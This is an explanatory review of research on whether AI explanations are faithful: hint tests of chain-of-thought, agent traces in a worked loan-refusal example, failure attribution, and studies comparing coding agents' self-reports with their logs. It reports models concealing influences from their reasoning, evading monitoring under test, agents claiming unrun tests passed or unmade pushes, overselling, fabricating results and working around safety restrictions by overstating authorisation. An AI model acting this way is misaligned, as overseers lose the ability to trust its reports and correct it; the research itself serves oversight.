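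Researchers test for each possibility differently. To look for hidden information, they reword the reasoning and check whether the model's answers get worse. For the second possibility, they alter or remove steps. To find reasons produced after the fact, they usually plant a hint. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without the hint and chooses, say, B. The researcher then asks again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, which is wrong. If the model switches to D, the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

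Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that suggested answers and similar cues changed models' answers without appearing in the stated reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so in their reasoning in under 2% of cases.

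Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate also varied by type of hint. It was 35.5% when the hint was that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, and 79.4% when the hint came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

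Using a rough keyword search, Young found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. A person who reads only the answer would therefore miss most of these influences, even when the model had mentioned them in its reasoning.

If a model changes its answer once after seeing a hint, that doesn't prove the hint caused the change, since a model may give different answers to the same question. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) therefore asks each question hundreds of times, both without a hint and with a hint attributed to a professor, a friend or a dog. Researchers can then estimate how much each hint changes the chance of a given answer.

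### What counts as mentioning the hint

The rates also depend on who does the judging. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases:

| Method | All hints | Hints from a professor |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 74.4% | 96.8% |
| Keyword search, then three AI judges for unclear cases | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| One AI judge, asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% | 53.9% |

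The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but often did not present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A model might note the opinion, work through the question and reach the professor's answer as if independently. Whether that counts as faithful depends partly on the definition of faithfulness. The definition also affects which model looks best, since Qwen3.5-27B came first by the second method and seventh by the third.

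DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young used more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possibly an updated version of the model, so the higher score doesn't mean that the model's reasoning had become more faithful.

Hints can also reach a model through documents it retrieves. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. The information came either in the user's message or through a tool, and either as a summary or as raw material such as emails. When answers matched the preference, the reasoning of every model was less likely to state a decision to follow it if the information had come through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. For every model, such statements were also less common when the information was raw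 than when it was summarized. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap between the tool and the user's message.

An influence is harder to leave out of a model's written reasoning when the model has to write out steps to use it. Suppose a hint gives the answer's position in the list, counting from zero, as the remainder when 17 × 3 is divided by 4. A model that can't work this out in one step has to write out the calculation to use the hint, so the hint's influence will be visible in the text. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports a replication of this idea on eleven models. The safeguard weakens as models learn to do more without writing anything down. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI describing the set of tasks that its GPT-6 Astra can complete without a chain of thought as "greatly expanded".

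OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model reports that it is less monitorable than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone reading its reasoning is less able to detect misbehaviour. The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI reports that the model broke safety restrictions less often overall. But it concludes that developers need ways to audit models that don't depend on the models' stated reasoning.

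### A signal for developers and an account for users

Stated reasoning can be useful to a developer even when it is incomplete. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face, if it had been running. A developer also sees many cases. If a certain kind of misbehaviour appears in the reasoning 70% of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once in five cases is 99.8%, provided the omissions are random, which they may not be. At a rate of 2%, the upper limit Anthropic found for exploits learned in training, the chance would be only about 10%.

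A user wants to know what produced one particular decision. Suppose something improper influenced 100 out of 1,000 answers, and the reasoning and final answers mentioned it at the rates Young's keyword search found for planted hints. If the user read the full reasoning and saw nothing suspicious, the chance of an improper influence would fall from 10% to about 1%. If she read only the final answer, it would fall to about 7%, which would hardly reassure her. Real influences may be mentioned more or less often than planted hints. Users may also be unable to read the full reasoning, because developers have reasons to withhold it, such as preventing competitors from training their own models on it.

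The best argument for treating a model's account as an explanation is that it helps people predict what the model will do. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who might have heart disease. Five other models predicted each model's answer to the second case after seeing its answer to the first, both with and without its explanation. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

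*gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)*

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30% of the possible improvement. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decide.

Most of that information didn't require special insight into the model. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The other model's explanation was therefore about nine-tenths as useful as the model's own. The remaining difference was consistent across all five families of models, which suggests that models have some self-knowledge. But 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. Gains also varied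 by subject, from 43% for diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas.

Mayne and colleagues also object that hint tests are becoming less informative because newer models are less easily swayed by hints. That may be true of the most advanced models, although hints still changed between 20% and 45% of answers in Young's tests. It is good for a model to resist a professor's wrong answer, but this doesn't make its explanations more faithful, and it leaves researchers with fewer cases in which to catch an unfaithful one.

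Predictive value is enough for some purposes. A head of lending could get some idea of how a model treats applicants from its explanations, especially by comparing many of them. But an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs the reasons for her own case, and an average gain of 30% doesn't show whether she received them.

### Right decisions with false explanations

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan applicant because of her postcode, but the explanation shown to the loan officer gives her missed payments as the reason. If she would have defaulted, the officer was right to follow the advice, but his trust in the model is unfounded because it rests on a reason the model never used. The model will also refuse the next applicant from that postcode, even if she has a perfect payment record, and the officer may be shown another sensible explanation.

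His trust could have a better basis. The bank could show him how often the model has been right about similar applicants, or let him remove the missed payments from the file and see whether the recommendation changes. In this case it wouldn't change, so he would know that the explanation was false.

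## Why a chain of tool calls is harder to explain

A bank's loan model takes a fixed set of inputs and returns one output, so a loan officer can test whether missed payments explain a decision by removing them from the file and running the model again. An AI agent instead makes a series of tool calls, which are requests to outside functions such as a search, a database query or a calculator. Each result can affect what the agent does next. The step-by-step record of the calls and their results is called a trace.

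Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, put the difference formally. An ordinary model makes a single prediction:

*y = f(x)*

Here *x* is the input, such as an applicant's file, and *y* is the output, such as her estimated risk. An agent produces a sequence:

*τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, sₙ)*

At each step, an agent takes an action based on its internal state and observes the result. Success or failure is a property of the whole sequence of steps. A feature attribution could in principle explain a single action, given the agent's state at that moment, but not how the agent got into that state.

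### An agent refuses a loan

Suppose the bank hands the whole job to an agent. A new applicant earns €3,500 a month before tax from an employer in Ireland, and the bank requires an income of at least £30,000 a year before tax. The agent takes five steps:

1. It fetches her credit file and finds no missed payments.
2. It sends her latest payslip to a document reader, which returns "monthly income: €2,600". This is her pay after tax.
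3. It multiplies by 12 and converts the resulting €31,200 at £0.85 to the euro, which gives £26,520.
4. It looks up the lending rule and finds the threshold of £30,000.
5. It refuses the loan and gives the reason "income below the threshold".

Her income before tax is £35,700, so she qualifies. But the reason accurately describes the last step, in which the agent compared £26,520 with £30,000. A counterfactual for that step, that she would have got the loan on an income of £30,000, would also be accurate, even though her income already exceeds that. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an ordinary program raises an error where it fails, while an agent can fail silently and show the effects many steps later.

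A refusal may also have causes in more than one step. If the applicant's form gives her salary as €42,000 a year, the agent could have caught the misread payslip by comparing the two figures. The refusal then has two causes, the misreading and the missing check, and correcting either would have prevented it.

Unlike the scoring model, whose inputs were set by the bank, the agent chose its own inputs. It opened the latest payslip rather than the last three or an annual statement. If that payslip had covered a month of unpaid leave, the figure could have been accurate even though the agent had chosen the wrong document. A list of the factors behind the refusal would not mention the documents the agent never opened.

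Some tools are as opaque as the agent. The document reader may be another AI model, and it may return a figure without showing which line of the payslip it came from. The trace would record €2,600 accurately, and every later calculation would be correct.

The path can also differ from run to run, so on another day the agent might open the annual statement and approve the loan. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that the output of hosted language models can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of rounding and how providers batch requests. As with planted hints, one rerun is not enough to show that changing the input changed the result.

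### Attribution methods and trace-based diagnosis

Chaduvula and colleagues tested attribution methods on a task that suits them, sorting job advertisements into IT and non-IT. They altered the advertisements slightly and checked whether the same words still ranked as most important. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, the rankings for a simple model based on word frequencies scored 0.86 and those for a small neural network scored 0.61.

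The agents attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 tasks that required browsing the web. GPT-5 read each trace, without knowing whether the agent had succeeded, and flagged six kinds of fault, such as choosing the wrong tool. On the airline tasks, the clearest sign of failure was poor state tracking, which means the agent's picture of the situation no longer matched the facts. GPT-5 flagged it in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of runs with this fault and 73.5% of runs without it. The abstract describes this as a 49% reduction, which is relative to the success rate without the fault; the absolute difference is 36 percentage points.

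To compare this with attribution, the researchers trained a second model to predict success from the six flags and applied SHAP to that model. SHAP ranked the faults sensibly by how much they mattered across all runs, but could not locate the mistake in any single run. This is a weak test of attribution because the flags did not record the order of the steps, so no method applied to them could have recovered it. A stronger test would have applied attribution to the agent's choices at each step.

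The diagnosis from traces has weaknesses too. GPT-5 assigned all the flags, and the reported percentages fit 19 failures and 31 successes, although the paper counts 22 and 28. Only two web tasks succeeded, so comparing them with the failures tells us little. A flagged fault also may not have caused the failure. Incorrect tool use was flagged more often in successful airline runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), which suggests that agents often recover from it.

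### How errors accumulate

More steps give an agent more opportunities to go wrong. If each step is right with probability *p*, the chance that all *t* steps are right is

*pᵗ*

Ten steps at 95% give 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, also turned the formula around to find how long a task can be before the success rate falls to one half:

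*number of steps = ln(0.5) / ln(p)*

This gives about 14 steps at 95% accuracy and 69 at 99%, so a small improvement in each step allows much longer tasks.

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects itself, none of which holds for real agents. If an agent immediately fixed half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy per step would rise from 95% to 97.5%, and a ten-step chain would succeed 78% of the time.

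Errors can also share a cause. Suppose the document reader fails on one payslip layout, which 5% of applicants have, and every later step goes wrong as a result. If nothing else fails, each step is right 95% of the time, and so is the whole chain. But steps that rely on the same misreading will agree with one another, so their agreement is no evidence that the payslip figure is right.

Past mistakes can make new ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues had language models keep a running total by looking up numbers in a list and adding them. They rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the models' answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Making the models larger did not solve this, but reasoning models were largely unaffected. The effect doesn't lower the 60% figure, which already counts any mistake as a failure, but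 it matters when an agent could otherwise have recovered from its first mistake.

The models were also less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when their history contained no errors. The researchers attribute this to the length of the history. The formula can therefore be too optimistic for long chains even before anything has gone wrong.

### When tools return false results

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents reject a tool's wrong answer when they know the right one, using 14 models and three tools. The agents answered 418 factual questions with a web search, summarised documents with the help of a second AI model, and solved 300 arithmetic problems by running code. The researchers started with correct results, which either came from the tool or were prepared in advance, and then altered the part that mattered. For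 example, a search for the German chancellor might name Olaf Scholz, who no longer held the office.

They measured how often the agents put the false content in their final answers, both overall and for the questions that a model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. The table gives the averages for plausible errors.

| Tool | False result adopted, all questions | False result adopted, questions the model could answer unaided |
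|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second AI model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after receiving altered search results. Even when the altered results substituted something unrelated, such as "11" for a chancellor's name, agents gave the false answer 12.6% of the time. Most of the 14 models were small or inexpensive, but four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, also repeated about half of the plausible errors in a smaller search test.

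False results did more damage when a task required two tools. Yang and colleagues gave six models 54 tasks that required finding a fact, through either a search or a second AI model, and then using it in a calculation. Average accuracy was above 98% when the tools returned correct results, but between 20% and 26% when both returned false ones. An agent that independently adopts each of two false results half the time will avoid both in only a quarter of runs.

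Trusting a tool over memory is often sensible, since a search may return newer information and code is usually better at arithmetic. The experiment measures what happens after a tool fails, not how often tools fail in practice. In their reasoning, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the code tasks where they adopted a false result, and stated the correct value in 73% and 64%. But across the search and code tasks, agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the final answers that contained false results.

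The most balanced remedy was an instruction to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. Across six models, it reduced adoption from 75% to 70% for search and from 40% to 30% for code, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right. At the bank, an agent with this instruction might check the payslip against the application form. But it would have to notice a conflict first, and it might miss one because €2,600 is an ordinary monthly income.

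### Acting before the evidence is in

An agent can also fail by acting on too little evidence, and a correct outcome can hide this failure. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refund for a duplicate charge. The agent refunds the right charge and amount without having checked that the charge was a duplicate. It may have looked up a different charge for the same amount.

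Lin and colleagues built 656 simulated cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. For each case, they specified which facts an agent had to establish before acting, and a program compared those facts with the agent's trace. They tested five models, each in two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps).

In the cases that called for one action, agents that acted did so before the evidence was complete in 37% to 67% of attempts, depending on the model and harness. Once they had the evidence, nine of the ten combinations of model and harness acted correctly at least 93% of the time, and the tenth did so 83% of the time. The agents' main weakness was therefore in gathering the evidence rather than judging it. Three combinations were at least 95% accurate when they only had to judge whether a proposed action was justified, but succeeded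 in at most 52% of the same cases when they had to investigate and act themselves.

The researchers then made one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases and ran three of the combinations again. The agents acted less often, but still did so in about half of the runs. When the person making the request claimed that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, the agents acted in 6 to 10 of the 43 cases, compared with 20 to 23 without the claim. The claim may have drawn their attention to the missing record, although the experiment can't establish why they held back.

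The choice of harness changed which cases succeeded. For Alibaba's Qwen model, the two harnesses produced different results in 134 of 570 cases, even when each result was the majority outcome of three runs. An explanation that describes only the model would leave out the harness's effect.

These tests, like a bank's own traces, can show that an agent opened a record before it acted, but not that the record influenced the action. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. An agent might read three payslips because its instructions require it and then refuse the loan for some other reason.

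### Turning a trace into an explanation

A trace may run to hundreds of entries, so few users would read one in full. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns traces into explanations for users. The program divides the task into requirements, such as "establish the applicant's income". At each step it records whether the agent behaves as though it has met a requirement, and whether the trace contains evidence for that. It labels a requirement "ungrounded" if the agent moves on without evidence, and missed if the agent has the evidence but ignores it. A language model then writes a short account using only the program's report.

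The researchers ran the program on 548 traces from question-answering tasks. For 32 of them, a person also filled in the report by hand. The program matched between 64% and 90% of the person's entries on average, depending on the type of agent, with any discrepancy counted as an error. For the type where the program did best, a language model that filled in the same report in one go matched only 7.5%. A fluent summary of a trace from a single prompt may therefore be an unreliable account of what the agent did.

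The program does not check whether the agent's answer is correct. In the loan case, the document reader did return an income of €2,600, so the report would probably mark the income requirement as supported by outside evidence. The report would still help a reviewer check the refusal by showing the step where the figure entered the chain, but the reviewer would then have to open the payslip to verify the figure.

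### Finding the decisive step

Developers usually want to know which step to fix. *FALAT* (2026), a method for tracing failures, defines the decisive error as one that, if corrected, would have led to the right outcome. The simplest approach is to ask a language model to find it in the finished trace. The best approach in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) identified the responsible agent in a group of cooperating agents 53.5% of the time, but the exact step only 14.2% of the time.

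Newer methods follow the dependencies between steps. *DeFA* (2026) gives an example in which one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another compares two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appears at step 19. The method identifies step 16 as the source of the error, as does the human label. However, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous, since finding the decisive step can require expert knowledge.

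A language model that labels the cause of an agent's failure by reading a finished trace also has to guess what would have happened if the suspected cause had been different. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that such a label can't separate a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. They want researchers to change the suspected cause and run the agent again.

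Shah's method does this. It keeps everything before a chosen step as it was, lets the agent make that decision again, and continues to the end. Because the result can vary, it repeats this many times and counts the outcomes. Suppose that in the loan case the agent would open the annual statement instead of the payslip in 40% of runs, and would then approve the loan. With 100 reruns from each step, the results might be:

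| Agent starts again from | Refusals in 100 reruns |
|---|---|
| Step 1: fetch the credit file | 60 |
| Step 2: read the payslip | 60 |
| Step 3: convert the currency | 100 |
| Step 4: look up the rule | 100 |
| Step 5: refuse | 100 |

Starting again from step 1 also repeats step 2, so step 1 looks as important as step 2. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which starting again still makes a statistically clear difference, which here is step 2. From step 3 onwards the agent already has the wrong figure, and nothing it is likely to do will save the application.

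If the agent always opened the same payslip and the reader always returned €2,600, every rerun would end in refusal, so the method would find no decisive step. An investigator would have to replace the reader's result with €3,500 and see whether the agent then approved the loan. Shah's software allows this kind of replacement, but the investigator has to know or guess the correct result.

Joint causes need a different calculation. If either a correct reading or a check against the application form would have reversed the refusal, testing each correction separately makes each step appear fully responsible. Shah instead divides responsibility among the steps in the same way that SHAP divides it among inputs. In a simulated three-step task that failed only when two particular steps both went wrong, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those steps and almost nothing to the third, which was close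 to the known answer.

Shah tested the method only on small simulations of this kind, where the right answer was known in advance. The demonstrations used simulated tools because rerunning an agent with real ones can have consequences. For example, a bank that reran its loan agent a hundred times might run a credit check on the applicant and send her a letter each time.

Researchers can also create failures so that the cause is known in advance. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting one error. Each run can therefore be labeled with the step that caused it to fail, though inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones agents make on their own.

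### When a replay does not match the original

All these experiments depend on restoring the agent's situation exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this by saving a simulated task at 24 points and continuing from the saved copies, with a fixed program in place of a language model and simulated tools that failed at random. The copies passed a check that they were identical, but the continued runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

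The copies had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when tools failed. Once the researchers saved it too, every continued run matched the original. Even before this fix, five runs from the same copy had matched one another, so comparing replays only with other replays would not have revealed the problem. The task's final score was the same in every case, and the experiment used no language model, so it is unclear how much such differences would affect a real agent. A bank would also have to restore the exchange rate, the credit file and the lending rule as they were on the day of the decision.

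Correcting the agent's history without undoing its actions can also make the history inconsistent. Suppose an investigator replaces €2,600 with €3,500 in the history after the agent has sent the refusal letter. The history now contains an applicant who qualifies and a letter refusing her, which the correct payslip reading would probably never have produced together. To find out what the agent would have done with the correct reading, the investigator has to restart it from a point before it sent the letter.

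## What agents say about their own work, and whether users can check it

When an agent finishes a job, it usually sends the user a closing message, and many users read little else. A bank's loan agent might write, "I checked the applicant's credit file and payslip. Her income is too low, so I have refused the application." The head of lending can't tell from this message that the agent mistook pay after tax for pay before tax.

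### Plan, log and self-report

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes three records an agent leaves. The stated plan is what the agent says it will do, in prose or a task list. The log contains the tool calls it made. The self-report is its final account of what it did and how it turned out. The agent writes the plan and the self-report, but the harness logs the calls as they happen, so a reader can use the log to check the other two.

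Many interfaces show each tool call next to the agent's description of it, and a reader can easily mistake the description for the record. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, describe a person who used an agent to order food. According to the trace, the agent had added three items to the cart. The person believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two.

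### How much of the work a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the three records in 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The agents made 355,942 tool calls in total. A language model split each self-report into separate claims, and then either simple rules or the model matched each claim to at most one call. The researchers defined omission as the share of calls that no claim referred to:

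*omission = 1 − (tool calls that a claim refers to / all tool calls)*

Suppose the loan agent made five calls, and its message mentions three of them: fetching the credit file, reading the payslip and refusing the loan. The message leaves out the currency conversion and the search for the lending rule, so omission is 1 − 3/5 = 40%.

In the coding sessions, reports left out an average of 90.6% of actions, mentioning about one in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave each report to a language model and asked it to reconstruct the log as a list of action types, such as reading a file or running a command. The reconstructions averaged 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

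Both figures largely reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so a session with those numbers has an omission rate of at least 93% (1 − 4/59), even if one claim covers several actions, as "I updated all twelve tests" does. The reconstruction score has a similar limit, since a list of four correct actions would score only 0.13 against a log of 59.

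An agent can also leave calls out of its report without saying anything false, and a good summary has to leave out most of them. An omission matters if the reader needed the information. The formula can't show this because it gives every call the same weight, so an unmentioned file search counts as much as an unmentioned deletion. About 0.3% of the calls looked like irreversible commands, such as deleting a whole folder. A user would want to know about nearly all of those, but the study doesn't report how many the agents mentioned.

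A short report is also a weak sign that the developer will later change or remove the agent's code. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where this happened. The claim in the paper's abstract that omission did not depend on later correction slightly overstates this result.

### Reports that drift towards the plan

Agents often depart from their plans. In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, they abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. Developers were no more likely to change the code afterwards when the agent had departed further from its plan, so these departures were not a sign of trouble.

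Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether the self-report then describes the plan or what the agent really did. They turned all three records into sequences of action types and calculated what they call repair:

*repair = share of the report that fits the plan − share of the report that fits the log*

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file, then stops. It reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported actions match the plan, but only one matches the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A negative value would mean that the report was closer to the log than to the plan.

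Median repair, the extent to which a report favoured the plan over what the agent did, was zero across 2,327 sessions, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But repair rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. The researchers conclude that when an agent abandons its plan, its report describes the work as closer to the plan than it was.

Some of that correlation is built into the measure. Repair can be above zero only when the agent has departed from the plan, because if the log contains every planned step in the planned order, any part of the report that fits the plan must also fit the log. The researchers adjusted for the length of the three records, but that doesn't remove the problem. They could test for it by pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session. If repair still rose about as steeply, the drift would be a product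 of the formula.

If the drift is real, it would undermine a common way of checking agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. They found that the developers relied heavily on the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done. If the agent's report matches its plan, a developer may not check the log, even when the log differs from both.

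### Claims that the log doesn't support

Some reports do more than leave things out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared a sample of claims with the logs by hand and found cases like these:

| Claim in the self-report | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| All tests pass | Searches through the test files, but no command that runs the tests |
| Pushed the changes to the remote copy | File edits and a status check, but no push |
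| Created a request to merge the changes | Calls that inspect an automated test run, but none that creates a request |

The claim about tests shows how coarse the repair measure is. The agent searched the test files by running commands, which the log records as "execute", the same type it uses for running tests. The claim would therefore count as matching the log, even though a human reader would see no match.

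The study can't establish how common such claims are. A language model judged 35.3% of all claims unsupported. To check its judgement, the researchers coded 99 claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. The model found support for 67% of them and the researchers for 36%. The model and the researchers agreed on 56% of the claims, which is little better than chance, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the 35.3% figure.

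The hand coding doesn't give a rate either. The researchers chose the 99 claims from those the simple rules could not match, and chose them to cover the model's different verdicts, so they are not typical of all claims. An unsupported claim may also be true, for example if the developer ran the tests in another window.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines a narrower problem and reports severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions from the same public collection. Overselling means making overconfident, misleading or false statements, such as declaring unfinished work complete. At that rate, a developer who ran ten sessions a day would meet a severe case about once every six working days. The rate excludes milder cases, and because it counts sessions, it doesn't show what share of claims are false.

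An agent can give a false report without planning to deceive anyone. *Why do models task game* describes how DeepSeek v4 Pro made rough calculations in its reasoning and used them to conclude that it might have succeeded at a task. A user who searched that reasoning for an intention to mislead would probably not find one. Reading the reasoning therefore can't replace checking the log, even setting aside doubts about whether stated reasoning is faithful.

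### What developers publish about misreporting

Developers of AI models publish system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and risks, and some of these cover how models describe their own work. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, quotes an improvement from the card that Anthropic (2026) published in June for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The blog gives the rate of dishonest code summaries as 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. A rate as high as 65.2% probably comes from a test designed to tempt a model into misreporting, so neither figure measures how often users receive a dishonest summary.

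Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, states that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it has completed a task, but is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use also found rare cases in which the model worked around safety restrictions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

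OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes the model fabricating research results, according to the blog post *GPT-5.6 Sol Cheats the Test* (2026).

These accounts can't be used to rank developers, since each chooses its own tests and definitions, but they suggest that newer models can misreport less in some situations and more in others. A bank that replaced its agent's model would have to check a sample of the new model's reports against the logs before relying on those reports.

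### What people look at in practice

Users can, in principle, check an agent's self-report against its log. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched the log while the agent worked, and those who did tended to "eyeball" it. They did most of their checking afterwards, by reviewing the code. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's understanding of the code. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demo prototype.

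Reviewing the result became harder as agents did more of the work. Developers told interviewers that they understood code less well when they had not written it, and that they had to review everything again after each correction because the agent might have changed something else. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which is risky if the only evidence that the tests passed is the agent's own statement.

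Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and all were experienced users of agents. The interviews show how some well-informed people cope, but not how common each habit is. Checking an agent's work is harder for a loan officer, who may have no equivalent of running a program's tests.

### Three studies of people checking traces

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied what happens when people examine an agent's trace. They ran three studies at Microsoft Research, with 12 participants each, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its trace shows the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

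In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them went on to get the right answer. Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, and some had doubts about what the agent was doing but decided not to check.

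The researchers then designed three shorter displays and asked participants to judge answers the agent had already produced. Eight participants had also taken part in the first study. The full trace remained available.

| Display | What it shows | Right verdict on wrong answers | Right verdict on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
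| Citation | A short written account with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of what the answer must satisfy, and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best and took longest. But each display came with different tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier to judge. The percentages for wrong answers also correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements.

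For the final study, the researchers recruited 12 new people and built an interface around the specification. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant part of the trace. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

| Measure | Original trace | New interface | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
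|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Participants caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but they were hardly more accurate, and they were more confident when they were wrong. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The small gain in accuracy came from two right answers that participants rejected with the original trace but not with the new interface.

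The samples are so small that the size of these effects is very uncertain. The intervals for accuracy and time include zero, and the one for confidence barely excludes it. The confidence result is based on 11 missed errors with each interface, and one person could contribute two of them. The studies are better evidence of capable people overlooking errors in a trace and of the reasons they give for accepting wrong answers. But the participants all worked for a large technology company and had used agents before, so they may not represent bank staff.

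The experiment could also understate the benefit of a better display. Participants could use the web, and many did the task themselves, which would have helped them equally with either interface. Several said they wouldn't make this effort in everyday life.

### Why a reasonable process is convincing

In the study of the three displays, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Others compared the steps with what they would have done and found nothing odd.

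This is a sensible way to catch an agent that has chosen a bad method, and participants did find some errors with it. It fails when the method is good but the agent carries out one step badly. "Read the payslip, work out the annual income, convert it to pounds and compare it with the threshold" is what a careful loan officer would do, and the description is the same whether the agent read pay before tax or after it.

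A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence that an answer is right if most wrong answers come with one too. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and its process looks reasonable whenever it is right and in 90% of the cases where it is wrong. Seeing a reasonable-looking process should then raise a reader's confidence in the answer from 80% to only about 82%.

The flowchart, which focused most on the process, had the worst results for wrong answers. But participants also struggled when a display left out the process. Some found the specification disjointed, and they opened the full trace more often with it than with the other displays. They needed the order of events to make sense of the evidence, though seeing that order could also reassure them too easily.

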